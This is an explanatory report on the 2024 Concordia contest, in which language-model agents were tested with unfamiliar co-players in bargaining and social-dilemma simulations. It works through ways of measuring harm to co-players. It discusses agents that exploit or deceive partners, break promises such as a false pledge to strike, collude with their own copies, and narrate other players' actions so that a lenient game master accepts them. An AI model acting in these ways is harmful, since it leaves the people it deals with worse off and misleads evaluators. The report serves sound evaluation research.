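# Measuring harm to others when language-model agents meet unfamiliar co-players: the Concordia contest and its alternatives

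## The Concordia contest and its unfamiliar co-players

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly queries a large language model, a neural network that produces text, and treats the replies as decisions about what to say or do. Such agents can bargain, make plans and exchange promises with people and other agents, and can leave them worse off. Researchers study these encounters in simulations, where they can record what happens to everyone involved. Concordia is an open-source software library from Google DeepMind for building such simulations. In the autumn of 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, and its academic and industrial partners used Concordia to run a public contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Teams submitted agents, and the organisers tested them among characters that neither the agents nor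 their designers had met before. The organisers wanted to measure cooperation, but the same encounters are also relevant to how an agent treats strangers when it could gain by leaving them worse off.

The method descends from agent-based modelling, a technique from the social and natural sciences in which many simulated individuals follow simple rules and the researcher watches what the group does. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, which replaces those rules with a language model. The individuals talk to each other in ordinary English, and a language model also runs the world around them. Social scientists who build such simulations want them to resemble human society, whereas evaluators want to find out which agent performs better under equal conditions. *Multi-Actor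 Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) calls this second aim "Evaluationist". It requires standard situations, a fixed measure of success and partners the agent has not practised with.

### One turn, step by step

Every Concordia simulation has players and a game master. The game master is a narrator program built on a language model. Like the storyteller in a tabletop role-playing game, it keeps track of the world and determines what happens when a player acts.

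A bargaining scene from the contest illustrates the loop. One of the submitted agents plays Maeve, a merchant selling slightly bruised apples to Linnea, who offers one coin apiece. Maeve's agent receives the offer as English text, called the observation. The agent's code stores the observation in a long-term memory and then updates its components, modules that each hold a statement about one aspect of the situation, such as who Maeve is or what she plans to do. A component can update itself by searching the memory, querying the language model or running ordinary program code.

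The code next turns the components' statements into a single prompt and asks the language model what Maeve does. Vezhnevets and colleagues write this step as

a ~ p( · | f(z) )

where z stands for the current statements of all the components, f is the function that arranges them as text, p is the language model's probability distribution over possible replies, and the sign ~ means that the action a is a random draw from that distribution. What comes out is an attempt, in words. Maeve's was to call one coin a bit low and to suggest one and a quarter.

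The game master then combines Maeve's attempt with its own memory and components, which describe the state of the world, to produce an event statement, a sentence that settles what happened. Next, it works out how the event affects the grounded variables, the quantities (money, goods, votes) that the simulation tracks as hard facts. At this step, it can stop a buyer from paying more than she has. Finally, it writes observations only for the players it determines have noticed the event. Linnea learns of the counter-offer, and the loop starts again with her.

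An agent can harm a co-player only if the game master rules that its attempt succeeded. Both the attempt and the ruling are sampled at random, so the same agent in the same position may deal fairly in one run and cheat in the next, which makes a single episode weak evidence of how it generally behaves. A co-player can react only to what the game master lets it perceive, so a player who never sees the outcome of a round has no way to know that a partner let it down. The library's release notes, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), list a fix on 13 November 2024, late in the contest's development phase, for a fault that had kept some players from seeing outcomes on certain steps.

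### Substrates, scenarios and modes

The contest took its vocabulary from Melting Pot, an earlier suite of tests for agents that learn by trial and error. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the suite, whose central idea is to separate a game from its players. A substrate is the game's rules and situation without the players. The agent under test is the focal agent, and every other player in the same episode is a co-player. A co-player that the evaluators supply is a background agent. A scenario combines a substrate with a particular set of background agents and specifies whether they are the majority or the minority.

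Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, the organisers' own report on the contest, write a scenario as a triple

G = ⟨E, ρ, m⟩

in which E is the substrate, ρ (rho) is the strategy of the background agents and m is the mode. There are two modes. In resident mode, copies of the focal agent form the majority of the group and the background agents are the minority. In visitor mode the background agents are the majority and the focal agent is the newcomer. The organisers wanted both because each exposes a different weakness. A resident population with a few uncooperative background agents in its midst shows whether the focal agent's way of cooperating survives people who abuse it. A visitor among cooperative background agents has to notice how things are done locally and fit in, even where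 its own habits, cooperative as they may be, are different.

The modes also change who can harm whom, and how. A lone visitor can cheat its hosts, while a group of identical residents can exclude the only background agent among them, leaving it with no other partners.

The organisers based the background agents on familiar patterns of human behaviour, including naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation (cooperating with those who cooperate). They chose the combinations so that most scenarios would be "cooperation-eliciting", meaning that a focal agent does well if and only if it takes the chances for mutual gain that come up. In some of the final scenarios, they included background agents that offered no such chance, to see whether the submissions would adapt. Smith and colleagues add that the test scenarios held many opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. So a focal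 agent could meet co-players that would exploit it as well as ones it could exploit.

### Five ways to lose by another's conduct

The contest had five substrates. Smith and colleagues describe each as a social dilemma, or close to one, in which individuals acting in their short-term interest can leave the group worse off.

In Reality Show, contestants play a series of short games, alternating between discussing strategy and committing to a decision. The games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Chicken rewards the player who refuses to yield, and Stag Hunt rewards a pair who trust each other to join a risky common effort. A contestant who keeps an agreement to cooperate loses out when the partner defects.

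Pub Coordination seems milder because the players have no open conflict of interest. They are friends who each decide which pub to go to. Each has their own favourites, and a pub may turn out to be closed. A player can still end up in the wrong place because a friend goes back on an arrangement or keeps quiet about a closure.

The apple sale above comes from Haggling, in which two to four merchants in a town named Fruitville negotiate over several rounds. A merchant loses if the other side negotiates a price that leaves her almost no gain, or if the other side is so stubborn that a sale that would benefit both falls through.

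In Labor Collective Action, the players are workers whose boss has cut wages. If enough of them strike, pay rises for everybody, including those who stayed at work. Strikers lose their wages while they strike, and they gain nothing if too few others join.

In State Formation, raiders threaten two villages. The villages' elders must agree on an alliance, win over influential villagers at home and then provide for the common defence. A village that contributes its share is left exposed if the other promises help but does not send it.

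In these situations, players can hurt one another mostly through talk, refusal and failure to do their part. They can suffer real losses in the game without anyone doing anything that looks like an attack, and the same act can be fair or underhanded depending on what the parties said beforehand. When a worker doesn't join a strike, the strikers lose the same amount whether or not he led them to expect he would, but he has betrayed them only if he did.

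### What the organisers held out

Machine-learning researchers usually build a system on one part of their data and keep the rest "held out" for a final test, because a system that has only memorised its examples will do badly on new ones. The contest did the same with scenarios. During the development phase, teams could submit an agent once a day, run it on public scenarios and see an automatic score. The final evaluation used 14 other scenarios that the teams had not seen.

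The organisers built those 14 scenarios from the same five substrates, changing the time and place of the story and the number of players. They also wrote new background agents, with strategies that the teams could not have studied. According to the release notes, the version of 25 November 2024, six days after the deadline for final submissions, included revised scripts for the evaluation phase and one more time-and-place module for Reality Show. The 14 scenarios averaged fewer than three per substrate, and those had to cover two modes as well as different casts.

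Teams did not know which strategies their agents would meet or which characters their agents would play. The organisers call this a "veil of ignorance", after John Rawls's thought experiment about choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society. Each instance of an agent started with its own life history, including memories, personality traits and a social position, so a design that suited only one sort of character was unlikely to do well.

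"Unfamiliar" therefore has a narrow meaning here. CBMM's *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from a research centre at MIT, said that groups would "also contain strangers" and that agents would face social situations that had not come up in development. NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest*, the official abstract, describes new co-players in unforeseen scenarios. Both descriptions are accurate as long as a new "situation" or "scenario" means a new cast and setting for a known game. Designers knew in advance that their agents would have to haggle, and they had two months to learn from the code what counted as a good bargain. For State Formation, which the release notes first list on 19 October, they had closer to four weeks.

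A wholly new game would be a harder test, and it would also test something different about harm. An agent that has never encountered a strike must work out that staying at work weakens the strikers' position before it can be said to disregard them. In the contest, designers could work this out in advance and write the answer into the code. At least one finalist, super_agent, did something similar by applying a fixed risk-averse strategy that its designers had adapted to each scenario. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal measure would cover a wide range of environments as well as a wide range of co-players, and they present the contest as a version that fitted a limited budget and timetable.

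In resident mode, most of a focal agent's co-players are copies of itself rather than strangers, and some teams designed their agents with this in mind. One entry, Sherlock, tried to detect possible colluders and changed its strategy according to whether it seemed to be in resident or visitor mode. Another, Secret AIgent, had a mechanism for recognising clones so that identical agents would cooperate. An agent of this type might be generous to its copies and harsh to everyone else, and an average over the whole group would obscure the difference. An agent's treatment of strangers is clearest in visitor mode, and can be seen in resident mode only if the background agents are considered separately.

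The co-players may also have been familiar in that they shared the focal agent's language model. The contest used one model, and Smith and colleagues list access to it as the only computing requirement for reproducing the experiments, which suggests that the background agents and the game master ran on it as well. If so, the co-players had new strategies but the same phrasing and common sense as the focal agent. The model's training text presumably also covered the underlying games. Vezhnevets and colleagues had raised this problem in 2023, pointing out that language models are trained on countless papers about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so simply asking one to play it proves little. Many researchers think that a different story with the same incentives avoids the problem, and the contest's pubs and fruit stalls can be seen as such stories.

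Still, the new co-players and scenarios seem to have made a difference. Several participants told the organisers that their agents scored much higher in development than in the final evaluation, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been overfitted, that is, tuned to the scenarios on which the teams had practised. There are other possible causes. In a survey after the contest, participants also complained about changes to the evaluation model partway through, and some of the final scenarios contained uncooperative background agents, which the development scenarios did not.

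### One small model, 25 teams and a final round

The contest drew 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent. The development phase ran from 15 September to 15 November 2024, and final submissions were due four days later. The organisers announced the winners at the conference in December.

All the agents ran on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google (parameters are the numbers a network learns in training). Teams submitted only the scaffolding, the code that connects an agent's observations to the model. This code determines what the agent remembers, which questions it asks, what it calculates and how it words the prompt. The rules capped the number of model calls an agent could make at each step. The organisers chose this arrangement so that a rich team could not win by paying for a stronger model. Because every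 entry used the same model, a difference in conduct between two entries comes from their code or from chance.

In the evaluation phase, the organisers first ran every entry on the held-out scenarios and ranked them by Elo, a rating system known from chess. The leading agents then played together in groups. Smith and colleagues give the number of finalists as five in some passages and six in others. Their final results list six entries, but one of these, rational_agent, is a baseline from the organisers, which probably explains the discrepancy. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, the results announcement of March 2025, is consistent with this, as it lists five teams, three of them winners and two honourable mentions. First place went to Taehun Cha of Korea University, whose agent looked for common ground among the other players while also considering its own expected profit.

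In the final, a finalist's co-players, apart from the baseline, were now other teams' entries, which nobody had designed to make a scenario elicit cooperation. This is closer to what an agent would meet outside a laboratory, but the results are harder to interpret, because a finalist may do poorly either because it played badly or because a rival played well.

The results are from 2024, on a model that was small even then. Smith and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to produce relevant output at all, so a broken promise in a transcript may be a strategic choice or a sign that the model lost track of the conversation. The contest is better evidence about a testing method than about how larger and later models treat the people they deal with.

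### What version 2.0 changed for evaluators

The contest ran on version 1.8.9 of the library. Version 2.0 followed in July 2025, and Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) describes it as simpler and more unified. The game master is now built from interchangeable components, as players are, so an evaluator can fix some rulings in code and leave others to the language model. Separate engines handle turn-based and simultaneous-move games, a distinction that matters wherever the second mover could take advantage of the first. Version 2.4.0, listed in Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026), lets evaluators switch off model-written observations to keep information from leaking.

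Version 2.0 also saves checkpoints from which a simulation can restart. In principle, an evaluator could stop an episode just before a bargain, replace the focal agent with a different one, and compare what the co-player ends up with under each agent.

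## What it means for an agent to harm a co-player

Replacing one agent with another and comparing what a co-player ends up with gives a workable definition of harm. Take a co-player j, say a background merchant who buys apples. The evaluator runs the scenario many times with the tested agent in the focal seat and averages the merchant's payoff. Then the evaluator does the same with a reference agent in that seat, an agent whose conduct serves as the standard of comparison. Harm is the difference between the two averages:

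H_j = E[u_j | π₀, G] − E[u_j | π, G]

Here u_j is the payoff of co-player j, π is the tested agent, π₀ is the reference agent, and G is the scenario, with its substrate, background agents and mode. E is the expected value, the average over all the ways an episode could go. If H_j is positive, the merchant did worse with the tested agent than she would have with the reference agent, and if it is negative, she did better. Resident mode has several focal seats, and copies of the reference agent fill all of them.

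The formula gives one number per co-player, and averaging these numbers too soon can hide harm concentrated in one group. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Most of us would think worse of a policy that harmed 1,000 people from one poor minority than of one that harmed 1,000 people picked by chance. The paper suggests naming the groups in advance and adding a penalty when the average harm in one of them exceeds the overall average by a set margin. In resident mode, the obvious group to name is the background agents.

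### One sale and four baselines

A reference agent is only one possible standard. In an invented sale, the focal agent is selling apples that cost it 2, and the buyer can resell them for 6. At a price p, the seller gains p − 2 and the buyer gains 6 − p, so their gains always add up to 4.

At a price of 4, the buyer and seller each gain 2. At 5.5, the seller gains 3.5 and the buyer 0.5. At 7, the seller gains 5 and the buyer loses 1. She would accept that price only if she misjudged the resale value, somebody misled her, or she felt she had no choice. Total welfare, the sum of everybody's payoffs, is 4 at all three prices, so an evaluator who records only the total cannot distinguish the equal gains at 4 from the buyer's loss at 7.

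The buyer's own payoff shows the difference, but whether it amounts to harm depends on the baseline. With no interaction, she would have had 0. A reference seller who always charges 5 would have left her with 1, and an even split of the gains would have given her 2. The best joint outcome is a total of 4 for the pair, not for her alone. In this table, positive numbers are harms and negative numbers are benefits, except in the last column, which gives the pair's shortfall from the best total.

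| Outcome | Buyer's gain | Against no interaction | Against the reference seller | Against an even split | Shortfall from best joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 4 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Price 5.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Price 7 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The price of 5.5 is hard to classify as harm or benefit because the buyer is better off than if she had never met the seller, slightly worse off than with the reference seller, and well short of an even share. If the reference seller were greedier and charged 5.8, the buyer would gain only 0.2, and a price of 5.5 would then count as a benefit of 0.3.

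Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* defends the no-interaction baseline, holding that you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing. This fits how people ordinarily talk about trade, since few would say that a shopkeeper harms a customer by charging a high price that is still worth paying. But it excuses people who should have acted and didn't. Beckers and colleagues object that if "no treatment" is the default in medicine, a hospital that turns everyone away harms nobody.

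An even split is closer to many people's idea of fairness, but to use it the evaluator must know what the apples are worth to each side and whether a unit of payoff means the same to both. Such comparisons of welfare are notoriously difficult. The protocol of Smith and colleagues avoids them by relying on prior knowledge of which behaviour counts as cooperative. The even split also treats every advantage in bargaining as a harm. Beckers and colleagues offer a less strict approach, in which the default is a range. If guests at a child's birthday normally bring a present worth $15 to $20, a present in that range neither harms nor benefits the child. An evaluator could treat any gain between 1 and 3 as ordinary trade, in which case the buyer who pays 5.5 suffers a harm of 0.5.

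The best joint outcome can serve as a baseline for an individual only with a rule for dividing the total. It is useful for measuring a different failure, in which the sale falls through and the pair loses 4.

For simulated encounters, I think the reference agent is the best main baseline because it faces the same co-players as the tested agent. If a background buyer is so stubborn that nobody could get a good deal from her, her stubbornness lowers both averages, so the tested agent isn't blamed for it. Using an even split as the baseline would not account for this. But the choice of reference agent has to be public, and it helps to report the no-interaction figure too.

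### What would have happened otherwise

The definition is a version of what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, an event harms someone overall if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred (Hanna, *Harm*, 2015). Accounts of this type were still dominant in July 2026, according to Adam Wingårdh's abstract for *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (LSE, 2026), although they face many objections.

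Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula that a machine could use. Let a be the agent's action, x the circumstances and y the outcome. Let ā be a default action, the one with which to compare a. Then

h = E[ max{0, U(ā, x, Y*) − U(a, x, y)} ]

where U is the utility of the person affected, Y* is the outcome that the default action would have had in that very case, and the expectation covers what remains uncertain about Y*. The "max" replaces negative differences with zero, so that only losses count. Benefit, b, is the same expression with the two utilities exchanged. Richens and colleagues prove that, on average over outcomes,

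E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b] − E[h]

If a is the tested agent and ā is the reference agent, the left-hand side is −H_j. H_j therefore equals expected harm minus expected benefit, so an agent can offset harm with benefit. Suppose a seller charges 3 in half of his runs and 7 in the rest, while the reference seller always charges 5. The buyer gains 3 or loses 1, for an average gain of 1. She would also gain 1 from the reference seller, so H_j is zero. The expected counterfactual harm, E[h], is 1, because in half of the runs she ends up 2 worse off than she would have with the reference seller.

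In this example the calculation is easy because the reference seller never varies. When both agents vary, the evaluator has to decide which of the reference agent's outcomes to compare with each of the tested agent's. Richens and colleagues illustrate the problem with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but only the second kills people who would have lived without it, who make up 10% of all patients. Detecting this harm requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each outcome comes about, as well as the survival rates. Restarting both agents from the same Concordia checkpoint ensures that their histories match up to that point. After that the conversations diverge, and there is no obvious way to pair a co-player's random reply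 to one sentence with her reply to another.

Richens and colleagues mostly consider a single agent taking a single action. An episode contains dozens of actions by several players, so the action in H_j is the choice of which agent plays. This makes the measure practical, but it does not show which sentence caused the harm.

#### Pre-emption

Suppose the tested agent sells the buyer the bad apples at 7, and she loses 1. A scrupulous reference agent would have refused to sell them, but another merchant in Fruitville would then have sold her equally bad apples at 7.5, and she would have lost 1.5. H_j is therefore −0.5, so by this measure the tested agent's sale benefited her. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one bad event prevents another. In Immerman's example, a man chokes a philosopher and would have dismembered him if anger management had not taught him restraint. The ordinary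 counterfactual account implies that the choking did no harm, whereas comparing it with doing nothing gives the expected answer that it did.

Richens and colleagues deal with pre-emption by measuring harm along particular causal paths. They would hold the other merchant's action fixed at what he actually did, which was to sell nothing. The buyer then ends up with 0 if the tested agent refuses, so the agent's sale does her a direct harm of 1. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) instead say that an action harms someone when her utility is below a default level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their test for causation lets the analyst keep some facts as they actually were while changing the action, so the agent's sale also counts as harm under their definition.

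The two groups disagree about how much freedom this leaves. Beckers and colleagues object that anyone allowed to choose the causal paths can tailor the verdict. Richens and colleagues reply with pairs of cases that share one causal structure but seem morally different. In one case, a thief takes one dollar from Bob before a better thief can take two. In another, a bystander shoots Bob painlessly before a torturer can kill him slowly. Most people would say the thief harmed Bob, but many would deny that the bystander did. Richens and colleagues conclude that direct harm and total harm are separate quantities, and that anyone asking about harm has to specify which one they mean. I find this persuasive for multi-player games. H_j measures total harm, so where other players could have stepped in, an evaluator should also run the comparison with their conduct held fixed.

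#### Failing to benefit

Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the simple counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him, which sounds wrong to most people. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by comparing Batman's action with a default action, which in this case is giving nothing. If a shop clerk withholds clubs that a customer has paid for, the default is to hand them over, so the clerk harms the customer. Beckers and colleagues use a default outcome instead. Waiters can expect a tip in the United States but not in much of Europe, so leaving no tip harms the American waiter but not the European one.

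Hanna is less willing to give up the original verdict. Someone who steals medicine on its way to a patient harms the patient by preventing a benefit, and Hanna argues that Batman does Robin a small harm of the same type if he really would have given him the clubs. Hanna suspects that people resist this because they tend to call an act harmful only when they think it wrong. His position is attractive for measurement because it separates the size of a loss from whether anyone had a duty to prevent it. It also means that a positive H_j does not by itself show that the agent acted wrongly.

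#### The choice of default

Neither group gives a method for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues compare this choice to choosing the control treatment in a medical trial, which the definition of a treatment effect also leaves to the researcher. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, forthcoming in *Noûs*, argues that many objections to the counterfactual account arise because it applies one criterion to every act, when only some alternatives are relevant in a given situation.

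The reference agent always scores zero for harm because its actions are compared with themselves. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows the guidelines can still harm a patient who turns out to be allergic to the prescribed drug. Richens and colleagues answer that the doctor's act is harmless only compared with the guidelines, and that anyone who wants to know what the drug did should compare it with no drug. Similarly, if an evaluator uses a popular commercial agent as the reference, and that agent habitually overcharges, then any agent that overcharges to the same extent will appear harmless.

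Beckers and colleagues avoid a single default action by considering every alternative open to the agent. In their quantitative version, harm is

max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

where u is the person's actual utility, d is the default utility and u′ is her utility under the alternative; the analyst takes the largest value over all the alternatives. The "min" keeps the formula from demanding the impossible. If a diner should tip $20 but has only $5 in her wallet, a tip of $5 does no harm and a tip of $1 does. An agent that speaks English, however, has more possible replies than anyone can list, and Richens and colleagues raise much the same objection about complex settings. A reference agent is a compromise, a single alternative that someone can actually run.

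### The strike-breaker and the stubborn friend

The contest's Labor Collective Action substrate illustrates these difficulties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike costs each striker 2 in lost pay and brings all five workers a raise worth 5 if at least four of them strike. Three workers strike, one would never strike, and the tested agent keeps working after telling the others it would join. The strike fails, and each striker loses 2.

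Had he kept his word, each of the others would have gained 3, so the harm is 5 each if the reference agent strikes. If the reference agent openly refuses, the others give up the idea and keep their pay, so the harm is 2 each. If his seat had been empty and the three had walked out anyway, they would have lost the same 2, so on that baseline he did them no harm. I would give most weight to the second figure, because it isolates the loss his false assurance caused the people who relied on it. The first figure also includes the pay rise his sacrifice would have won them, which raises the golf-club question again of whether he owed them that sacrifice.

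If a worker's four colleagues all strike, they win without him. He collects the full 5 and they get 3 each. H_j is zero when the reference agent strikes, even though the worker took a free ride. If the threshold is raised to five and two workers stay at their posts, neither could have saved the strike alone. On the simple counterfactual account, then, neither did harm, although together they ruined the strike. The causal test used by Beckers and colleagues treats the two absences together as the cause and each as part of it. H_j also captures the harm when both workers are copies of the focal agent in resident mode, because the evaluator replaces all the copies at once. It misses the harm when one is a lone visitor and the other is a background agent.

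Any harm in Pub Coordination is milder. Suppose two friends prefer different pubs, and each values company at 2 and their favourite pub at 1. If the tested agent insists on his favourite and his friend gives in, he gets 3 and she gets 2. She gets 1 more than she would alone at her own favourite, but 0.5 less than she would average with a reference agent who tosses a coin for the venue. Their total is 5 in either pub. Hanna allows that someone who thinks such losses too trivial to call harm can set a minimum size, and her loss from one evening would presumably fall below it.

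If she is stubborn too, they drink separately and get 1 each. Compared with the outcome if a reference agent had given way in his place, she loses 2 and he loses 1, so their total drops from 5 to 2. Total welfare therefore falls when his insistence splits them up, but not when she gives in to it.

### Exploitation, spite, retaliation and incompetence

A co-player's loss is the same whatever caused it. In an example Hanna takes from the philosopher Ben Bradley, a boulder harms the person under it equally whether it fell or somebody pushed it. But an evaluator who wants to predict or correct an agent's conduct needs to know which of several possible causes led to the loss. The evaluator can start with the focal agent's gain, which is its expected payoff minus what the reference agent would have earned in the same seat.

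Exploitation means gaining from a co-player's weakness or trust at that co-player's expense. Payoffs can show the focal agent's gain and the co-player's loss, but not the weakness or trust. For example, the payoffs are the same whether a buyer knows the market and pays 5.5 because she is in a hurry, or pays 5.5 because she believes everything she hears.

When the focal agent also loses, the payoffs are even less informative. Suppose the reference seller would have sold at 4, but the tested seller lets the sale collapse, so both sides get 0 instead of 2. Three explanations fit these payoffs. The tested seller may have acted out of spite, accepting a loss to inflict one. He may have been retaliating because the buyer cheated him in an earlier round. Or he may have been incompetent, losing track of the negotiation and repeating an offer the buyer had already turned down.

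To separate these causes of harm, an evaluator has to change the situation and run it again. A rerun in which the buyer was honest in the earlier round tests directly for retaliation, which should then disappear. Round-by-round payoffs at least show who harmed the other first. Final totals can make retaliation look like exploitation, because deterring further cheating can raise the agent's own payoff in the long run. An incompetent agent should do about as badly in a task where its mistakes hurt only itself. If the agent understands the situation, has no grievance and still gives up some of its own payoff to make someone else worse off, the remaining explanation is spite. Even then the evidence is indirect, because a language model's stated reason for an action is just more generated text.

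Some agents in the contest may well have been incompetent. Smith and colleagues list selfish decisions among the submitted agents' common failures, along with getting distracted from the task and losing track of a goal, and often attribute these failures to the underlying model. In describing the test scenarios, they also group vulnerability to exploitation with poor decision-making as irrational behaviour. That grouping may be good enough for a contest about achieving mutual gains, but a study of harm needs to distinguish an agent that others cheat from one that reasons badly.

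### Harms that no payoff records

The discussion so far assumes that u_j includes everything that matters to the co-player, but a payoff built from Concordia's grounded variables leaves out much of what people do to each other in conversation. A seller who calls the buyer an idiot and then charges 4 has done her no harm by any column of the table. A threat to ruin her business lowers her payoff only if it makes her pay more, say 7, and even then the payoff doesn't show that a threat caused the loss.

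Some philosophers would count such things as harms without comparing payoffs. Rabenberg's *Harm* reports that Seana Shiffrin thinks of harm as a condition that clashes severely with a person's own will. A merchant who signs under threat may be in such a condition even if the price is fair. Richens and colleagues discuss Elizabeth Harman's account, which includes causing someone mental discomfort, but they object that lists of intrinsically bad states leave out obvious harms, such as the theft of half a lottery jackpot from a winner who remains rich. That objection applies to using such a list alone, so an evaluator can still count insults and threats in addition to H_j.

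One could in principle include an insult in the payoff, since U in the formula of Richens and colleagues stands for everything the person cares about. But someone must then decide how many coins to deduct for an insult, and the harm score will depend on that guess. It is also far from clear that a character played by a language model minds an insult in any sense. The insult is still worth recording because the same words would hurt a human in her place.

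Evaluators can partly measure broken trust if the game lasts long enough for it to affect later payoffs. A merchant whose partner has betrayed her may refuse good offers the next day, from him and from strangers, and so earn less. Evaluators can detect this loss by continuing the episode for several rounds after the betrayal, ideally with a new and honest partner. If the betrayal comes in the last round, her payoff falls only by the amount she lost on that sale.

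## How the contest scored agents, and what it left out

The contest ranked agents by their own payoffs and counted co-players' outcomes only insofar as they affected those payoffs. The organisers justified this by arguing that in the right kind of scenario, an agent can earn well only by making its partners better off too. Whether we can learn anything about harm from the published rankings depends on that argument, and on the steps that turned an English transcript into a number.

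### From a transcript to a payoff

Smith and colleagues write in their appendix that a "language model-based reward model" scored each agent on the outcomes the game master produced, and that the scoring varied greatly between environments. They give no payoff formula for any of the five substrates.

According to the library's *Changelog*, by version 1.8.9, which the contest used, Concordia had a payoff component for coordination games, another for Schelling diagrams, and an inventory component that tracked possessions. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows a player's payoff for cooperating and for defecting, depending on how many other players cooperate. In the invented strike from the previous section, a worker with three colleagues on strike gets 3 for joining them and 0 for staying at work. With four colleagues on strike, he gets 3 for joining and 5 for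 staying at work. Once the program has determined who did what, it only has to look up each payoff on the diagram.

So some of the scoring was probably ordinary arithmetic, applied to a record of what each player had done. A bug that the developers fixed on 19 October 2024 also suggests this. The inventory and Schelling components had crashed whenever a player's attempt contained a colon followed by a space, which is typical of code that splits text at that mark. For coordination games, designers could also enter a table of relationships, such as friendship or rivalry, so that a player's payoff could depend on which other players they ended up with.

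The contest scored agents by their focal return, which is the newcomer's payoff in visitor mode and the average payoff of the focal agent's copies in resident mode. According to the caption of Smith and colleagues' overview diagram, the game master also computed the co-players' scores, so the program had the figures needed to calculate harm. It is less clear whether anyone kept them. The *Changelog* mentions scripts that evaluated the submissions and calculated their Elo ratings, but not which payoffs those scripts stored. Only the code of version 1.8.9, which the organisers have made public, could show this.

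### When the game master gets it wrong

If the game master misjudges an event, the payoff will be wrong too. The *Changelog* lists several repairs that show how this could happen. On 17 September 2024, the developers added an option that stops the inventory from ever increasing the amount of an item, probably because it had sometimes created apples or coins from nothing. They left the option off by default. Two weeks earlier, they had rewritten the game master's prompt so that it equivocated less. In May, they had stopped it from inventing direct quotations, which would be a serious fault in any study of who lied to whom.

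Another repair was to AccountForAgencyOfOthers, a component that could fail when the language model didn't follow the requested format. Judging by its name, it keeps one player's attempted action from deciding what another player does. Suppose Maeve's agent writes that Linnea gladly pays 7 for the apples, and the game master records this as an event. Linnea has lost money in a sale she never agreed to. Nobody deceived or pressured her, but her loss looks the same in the log as if somebody had.

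Errors that affect all agents equally mostly add noise, which averaging over more runs reduces. But a game master that tends to accept confident narration as fact would favour agents that narrate confidently, and more runs would not remove that bias. Comparison with a reference agent removes it only if the reference agent writes in a similar style. An evaluator could measure the problem by having people check a sample of rulings against the transcripts, but Smith and colleagues do not report an error rate for the game master's rulings.

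The contest paper reports that some scores came out as minus infinity and were replaced with the lowest value possible in the scenario, but it doesn't explain where these scores came from. If they came from crashed runs, a software failure counts the same in the averages as a run in which an agent's partners cheated it out of everything.

### From payoffs to ratings

Payoffs from different scenarios are in different units, and even two runs of one substrate can have different random settings. To calculate averages, the organisers therefore put each payoff on a common scale:

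score = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Here r is the focal return, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest values theoretically possible in that scenario. The worst possible result becomes 0 and the best becomes 1.

For the ranking itself they used Elo, which needs to know only which of two entries did better. Each entry has a rating R. The share of comparisons that entry A should win against entry B is

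E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and after each comparison A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that controls how fast ratings move. An unexpected result therefore shifts a rating more than an expected one.

MegaMind, the highest-rated entry in the first phase, reached 1588, and the organisers' baseline, rational_agent, reached 1477. The gap of 111 points gives E = 0.65, so MegaMind should win about 65 of every 100 comparisons with the baseline. It should win about 52 of every 100 against the second-placed entry, rated 1577, and about 73 against the last-placed entry, rated 1412.

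In this phase the entries faced the organisers' background agents, not each other, so an entry "won" by earning more than another entry did. In the invented apple sale, a seller who gets 5.5 from the buyer beats a seller who gets 4. Elo ratings do not reflect the size of that difference or what either buyer was left with.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Elo is sensitive to noise when entries are close together, so they also ranked the entries by several voting methods. These treat each task as a voter that ranks the entries by how well they did on it. Copeland's method gives an entry a point for every rival it beats by majority vote. Ranked Pairs locks in the clearest majorities first and skips any that would contradict them. Iterative Maximal Lotteries selects winners through a weighted lottery. Like Elo, all of these methods use only the focal returns, so they don't count co-players'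 losses.

### Two definitions of the score

The organisers describe the score in two ways. In the formal part of their paper, Smith and colleagues score a focal agent by the proportion of players in the group who use jointly cooperative strategies. In the appendix, they write that the cooperation scores were based on individual returns and that average returns across scenarios determined the final ranking. The contest's web page, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024*, also contains both ideas. It defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", but announces a ranking by average returns.

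These definitions can favour opposite actions. If a worker joins his four colleagues on strike, all five players cooperate and he earns 3. If he stays at work, only four cooperate and he earns 5. The formal definition therefore favours joining the strike, while individual return favours staying at work.

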